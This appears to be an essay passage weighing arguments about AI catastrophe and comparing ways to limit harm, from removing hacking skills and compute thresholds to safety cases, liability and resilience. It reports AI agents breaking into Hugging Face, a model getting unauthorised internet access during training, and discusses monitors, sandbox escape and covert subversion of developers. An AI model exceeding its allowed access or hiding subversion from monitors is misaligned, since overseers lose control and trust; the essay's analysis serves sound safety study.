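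AI companies' motives for warning about catastrophe are less obvious than Lennard suggests. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies have usually played down the dangers of their products. A company that wanted to be left alone would be taking an odd risk by telling the public that its product might kill everyone.

A separate, testable claim is that talk of extinction distracts from current harms. Swoboda and colleagues break this into four supposed effects of such talk: more hype and investment, more influence for executives, more attention from companies to future risks, and more laws about future systems. They find little evidence that it causes any of them. For example, the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks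 from the largest models.

Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. Readers who distrust the AI companies' motives would, to be consistent, take this into account too, but the governor's decisions are on the public record regardless of who mentions them.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people to test whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract from its immediate harms. Participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. They were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction, and Hoes and Gilardi conclude that the headlines about catastrophe did not distract them from those harms.

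This is good evidence about newspaper readers but weaker evidence about governments and research funders, who have limited time and money and might neglect fraud while preparing for extinction risks. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, removing biased material from training data could reduce present harms but do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. Such trade-offs would be a reason to argue about budgets, but they would not make the neglected danger any less real.

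### Unlikely, or possible to bound?

Better facts about today's models may not settle these disputes. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning behind opinions that guests expressed on Lex Fridman's podcast. Of 209 conclusions about extinction, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides disagreed about causes and about what will happen next, but rarely about current facts. Yann LeCun, an optimist, expects countermeasures to keep up with new dangers, as they have in the past. Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, thinks there will be no second chance after extinction. The guests of one podcast are an odd sample of experts, but the same division appears in most of the arguments above.

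Two of those arguments would, if they succeeded, show that harms are easier to bound than the concern implies. If AI systems get power only when cautious organisations hand it over, that caution sets an upper limit on the harm, and if the list of serious targets is short, defenders can work through it. The chain-of-events argument could also provide a bound, but only if somebody justified a limit on a link that every route to catastrophe shares. It usually relies on guesses for each link, so it shows at most that a catastrophe is unlikely. Arguments from marginal risk tend to show that the added harm is small on average, although a good trial can bound one narrow part of it.

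The continuity hypothesis is a reason to think we may be able to manage without bounding the harms in advance. The attack on probability estimates and the charges about motives and distraction give no reason to think the harms are small or easy to bound.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who make most of these arguments, do not claim that anyone can bound the harms in advance. In their April 2025 essay, they agree with the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens that analysing risks beforehand suits AI poorly because the risks are so hard to ascertain before deployment. In their newsletter, they call AI's social effects three to five years from now "anyone's guess", even if the models stopped improving. They argue that outside limits usually work and that people can strengthen them, but they give no figure for the worst harm that could get past those limits. However, they deny that this uncertainty makes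 a catastrophe likely or justifies restricting who may build and release AI models.

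## Ways of limiting the harm from general systems

Premise 5 is that safeguards, institutions and physical bottlenecks do not reliably limit the large harms a general-purpose system could cause. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that people can strengthen these limits, so it matters which limits are available and how well each has worked. Some limits make a harm less likely, and others reduce its size.

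### Removing dangerous knowledge

One way to stop a model from doing something is to keep it from learning how. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. Exercises in finding software flaws and text about cyberattacks had ended up in two stages of the model's training, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot removed them and kept the general programming material.

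The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, while a similar version trained without the removal scored 90.5%. The removal therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which could matter a good deal in a long attack. If an attack needed ten independent successes of this kind in a row, its chance of working would fall from 37% to 12%.

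But an attacker can more than make up the loss by trying each step twice. The previous model scored only 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. About five-sixths of the improvement since then remained after the removal.

CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at the US military academy at West Point, explains why this kind of narrowing is difficult. A system that can reason like a PhD chemist will understand explosives, because both depend on the same competence. Similarly, a programmer who can repair a flaw in code can often see how to exploit it. To remove more of the hacking skill, Moonshot would have had to remove more of the programming skill, which is a large part of what its customers want.

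Removing specialised facts from a model seems to work better than removing skills. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtering hardly affected the models' other abilities, and they largely resisted relearning the material when trained on up to 300 million tokens of it. This is encouraging for open-weight models, since users can strip out their other safeguards. But the models could still use the missing facts when someone put them in the prompt, so a search tool might undo much of the benefit.

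Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability. This limits only marginal risk, so the limit loosens every time another company releases a model that is better at hacking.

Restricting how a model is used can limit harm much more firmly than restricting the model itself. For example, if an airline's refund chatbot can send only prewritten replies, that limit holds even for requests that nobody foresaw. However, the airline gives up nearly everything else the model can do.

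### Counting computation

Lawmakers cannot identify every dangerous model in advance, so some laws use the amount of computation in training to determine which developers must take extra precautions. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a hundred times the one the European Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

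A developer whose model passes the threshold must notify the Commission. It must then test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce Europe-wide risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a model below the threshold.

A threshold on training computation determines which companies have to take precautions. It does not itself limit the probability or size of a harm, so any protection comes from what those companies do. Its great advantage is that a company can estimate its computation before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do.

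The weakness is that computation is a poor guide to ability, and new figures from Anthropic suggest it is poorer than most outsiders thought. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the company's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published data on how its models were trained. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that set performance records.

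California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOPs of training compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that this threshold alone can miss capable models, and that relying on it left the attack on Hugging Face outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the recommendation easier to trust.

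backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the figures include reinforcement learning and worries that they undermine proposed treaties based on monitoring large computing clusters. "Most" still allows for exceptions, and a reader replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26. If so, the threshold would cover the strongest models this year but miss those just below them.

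A fixed training-compute threshold would not catch the same abilities for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could reproduce a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today with 10^25 in about 15 months, and with 10^23 in just under four years. A government could lower its threshold sixfold every year to keep up, but it would soon be regulating models that universities train for research. The rate could change, but any steady improvement would eventually have the same effect.

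Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed basing shared limits partly on loss, a measure of a model's error in predicting text. Loss is attractive because it reflects better algorithms as well as more computation. Kaplan answers that it does not capture what reinforcement learning adds later. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses of about 0.90 but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores 137, below o1 and o3.

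A cap on loss set between those values would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound", but limiting harm requires an upper bound. A cap might also push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. Kaplan would rather measure the finished model's abilities, its skill at evading monitors and how much it speeds up AI research.

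### Ability thresholds and staged release

Under an ability threshold, a developer commits to particular precautions once a model can do a particular thing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical training create and use biological or chemical weapons. The developer decides beforehand that this ability would be intolerable without strong safeguards, and tests each model for it.

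These commitments can change how a company develops its models. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached "Critical", a threshold for hacking ability in the company's own rules. It then extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes. Automatic classifiers now check the model's internal activity at every token, and staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot dismiss an alarm as false within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

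An expensive precaution is better evidence of commitment than a promise. But the determination came nearly four weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so an actual attack was part of the evidence that the company needed stricter rules. A threshold also covers only the abilities that somebody chose to list, and testers may fail to elicit even those.

Staged release, which Anthropic used for Claude Mythos Preview, limits the severity of harm because a failure that appears early can hurt only the first few users and the people they affect. It requires closed weights and does not limit harm that begins before the first stage. For that reason, OpenAI has moved its stages earlier. Under the rules in its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers.

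Nobody has measured how much these methods reduce harm, so the broader evidence is mostly opinion. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures and four kinds of risk. Depending on the risk, 51% to 78% agreed that thresholds set by an outside body, with an immediate halt when a model crossed one, would be effective, and 62% to 87% agreed that independent audits before release would be. The experts were told to assume that the law required these measures and that competent regulators enforced them, but few companies work under such conditions. Fewer than 8% of the experts came from industry.

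### One safety case, and an assumption that failed

A safety case sets out a developer's reasons for thinking a system is safe enough, so that others can look for flaws in the reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that such structured documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company described full safety cases as an aspiration and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before.

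Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, has agreed to check four claims at OpenAI, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out. They can serve as the skeleton of a safety case for the conclusion that a model will not secretly work against its developers during internal use:

1. Training gave the model no incentive for subversion. The evidence would be its training data, its scores and the records of changes made along the way.
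2. Strong tests do not elicit subversion, even when the testers try hard to provoke it.
3. The model has not attempted subversion in its work inside the company. The evidence would be logs and the alarms raised by monitors.
4. If a model did reason its way toward subversion, monitors would detect the reasoning.

The fourth claim matters more than its position suggests, because the second and third depend on nobody having seen any subversion, which proves little if nobody could have seen it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model would attempt subversion, and that monitors catch 95% of attempts. The chance of an undetected attempt is then 0.5%. But a model inclined to subvert its developers may also hide its reasoning well. If monitors would catch only half of such a model's attempts, the chance rises to 5%.

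Even a successful case of this form would cover only covert subversion. A model could satisfy all four claims and still delete a customer's files by mistake.

A safety case can be useful even when part of it turns out to be wrong, as OpenAI's experience in September shows. During a training exercise on 20 September, a model gained limited access to the internet. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes the company as saying that its safety case had assumed this could not happen. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed training in October with internet access blocked, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Agents the company had set to look for weaknesses had found them in almost every service that still connected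 its training systems to the outside.

Writing the assumption down was useful because it let the company see which part of its reasoning had failed and roughly which work to stop. But the original case did not justify a bound, because it was wrong about something as basic as whether a model could get online.

The November rules rely less on any one assumption. OpenAI now isolates models in several ways during training and continually has its strongest models try to escape. OpenAI says that if one layer of protection fails, others can prevent the harm or raise an alarm. But the layers may fail together, because a model clever enough to escape its sandbox (the sealed environment it runs in) is also more likely to fool a monitor.

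Outsiders need access to judge any of this. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the agreement but points out that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Amodei has argued that voluntary measures are insufficient and that regulators should be able to ban the release of models that prove too dangerous, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

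### Liability and insurance

Unlike the methods so far, liability does not, at least in principle, require somebody to decide what to look for. If a company has to pay for whatever harm its model does, it has a reason to prevent harms that no regulator has thought of, and it probably knows more about the model than any regulator does. Liability therefore works mainly by giving the company an incentive to make harm less likely. The payment compensates victims but does not reduce the original harm.

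Liability gives companies the weakest incentive to prevent the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the company's expected payment is at most $100 million, or 1% of that. A company that considered only its own finances would spend far too little on prevention.

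In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages when a system does modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. The developer would then pay for the risk while it still had the money. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. However, a court would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, and experts' estimates of such risks differ by orders of magnitude.

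There is little evidence yet of how courts will treat such cases. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A large penalty for an attack that did fairly little damage would resemble Weil's proposal more than ordinary compensation.

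Insurance could strengthen the incentive, since insurers can charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them. But insurers depend on losses mostly happening separately. Suppose an insurer covers a thousand online shops, each with a 1% chance a year of a £100,000 claim. If the claims are independent, it pays about £1 million in an average year and almost never more than £2 million. If the shops all use the same model, and a flaw in it causes every claim at once, once in a hundred years, the yearly average is the same, but the insurer owes £100 million in the bad year. It would have to keep that much in reserve for policies that bring in little more than £1 million a year.

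Insurers have said they worry that a single AI developer's mistake could cause many losses at once. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liabilities from AI. WR Berkley's wording would exclude claims from "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to apply its exclusions yet. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not one developer's mistake that caused a thousand or ten thousand losses. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

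These exclusions are modest evidence for premise 5, because insurers specialize in pricing uncertain losses and some would rather not price this one. They may just lack data, though, which is common with a new technology. Munich Re has sold cover for the performance of AI systems since 2018, so an AI system can be insurable when its task is well defined. Even then, the policy caps what the insurer pays, and the harm can exceed that cap.

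### Resilience or restriction

Society can also try to withstand harm, whatever its source. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments should put most of their effort into this kind of resilience, and much less into keeping powerful models from people who would misuse them.

Their case begins with nuclear weapons, which governments can restrict, at great expense, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and that is hard to make or hide. AI has no comparable bottleneck. The main techniques are widely known, and models that anyone can use are at most a few months behind the best. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, a government would eventually have to restrict open weights and even paid access to closed models, then do the same for the next powerful technology. One discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat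 the effort. That objection looks stronger since Anthropic revealed how little computation some of its leading models needed.

Kapoor and Narayanan also recall restrictions that look unwise now. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet. The American government also tried to control the spread of strong encryption, but courts and later administrations undid most of the controls, and encryption became the basis of online shopping and banking. Free programs have for years searched for software flaws much faster than people can, and defenders adopted them and software became safer.

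The comparison with those programs is imperfect. They mostly find places where software breaks, and an expert usually still has to turn the fault into an attack, whereas Mythos Preview could do both. Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect an easy transition. They admit that schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies are badly defended, and that restricting access to advanced models might help for a while. They also admit that resilience requires cooperation among many bodies, which American governments have been bad at. They therefore argue that outside limits could work if people paid for them, but Premise 5 is about whether those limits reliably work now.

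A more basic reply is that some harms leave no time to adapt. That depends on how long a defence takes compared with the warning. The UK's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind the leading ones, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It calls the resulting risk of misuse "irreversible", since nobody can recall the weights. Four months is usually enough for a software company to issue a repair after seeing a new hacking ability in a closed model, but not for a country to rebuild its hospitals' computer systems.

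Cryptography is a current example. *AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that after recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, American security agencies and eight large technology companies are urging a rapid change to codes that can withstand quantum computers. Banks, phones and government systems all have to make the change, but it will not protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded, because those had to be protected before they were sent.

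Restriction may also provide more time than Kapoor and Narayanan think. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, their Chinese competitors would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might stay about the same. These estimates of competitors' reactions are rough, but they suggest that a delay could help if someone uses the time to repair the hospitals.

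### How the five compare

| Method | What it mainly limits | Why it might work | Does it hold for harms nobody listed? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing a model or its use | Probability | The system cannot do the harmful thing | Yes, if every possible output is fixed; otherwise no | Related skills remain, or users add the missing knowledge |
| Computation thresholds | Neither directly | Large training runs tend to produce capable models | They can select the model, but the duties still depend on finding the harm | Efficient models fall below the line |
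| Ability thresholds, staged release and safety cases | Probability; staged release also limits severity | Tests, monitoring and containment | Staged release does in part; ability thresholds do not | Tests miss an ability, or an assumption is false |
| Liability and insurance | Probability, through incentives | Harm costs the developer money | Yes, up to what the developer can pay | The harm exceeds the developer's wealth, or insurers exclude it |
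| Resilience | Severity, and the chance that an attack succeeds | Defences work whatever the source of the harm | General ones such as backups do; targeted ones may not | The defence is missing or arrives too late |

Premise 5 is false for many smaller harms, because measures such as backups and prewritten replies cap them. It is currently true for the largest harms, because none of these methods has produced a justified figure for the worst that could happen. Using several methods together should work better than using any one alone, but the combination could still fail if one undiscovered ability defeated all the tests, monitors and outside defences.

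Developers have mostly worked on making harm less likely, which is the part they control. Hospitals, banks, software maintainers and governments control most of the ways to limit a harm once it has started. Many of them have less money and expertise than the AI companies, and they often learn what a new model can do only when its developer tells them.
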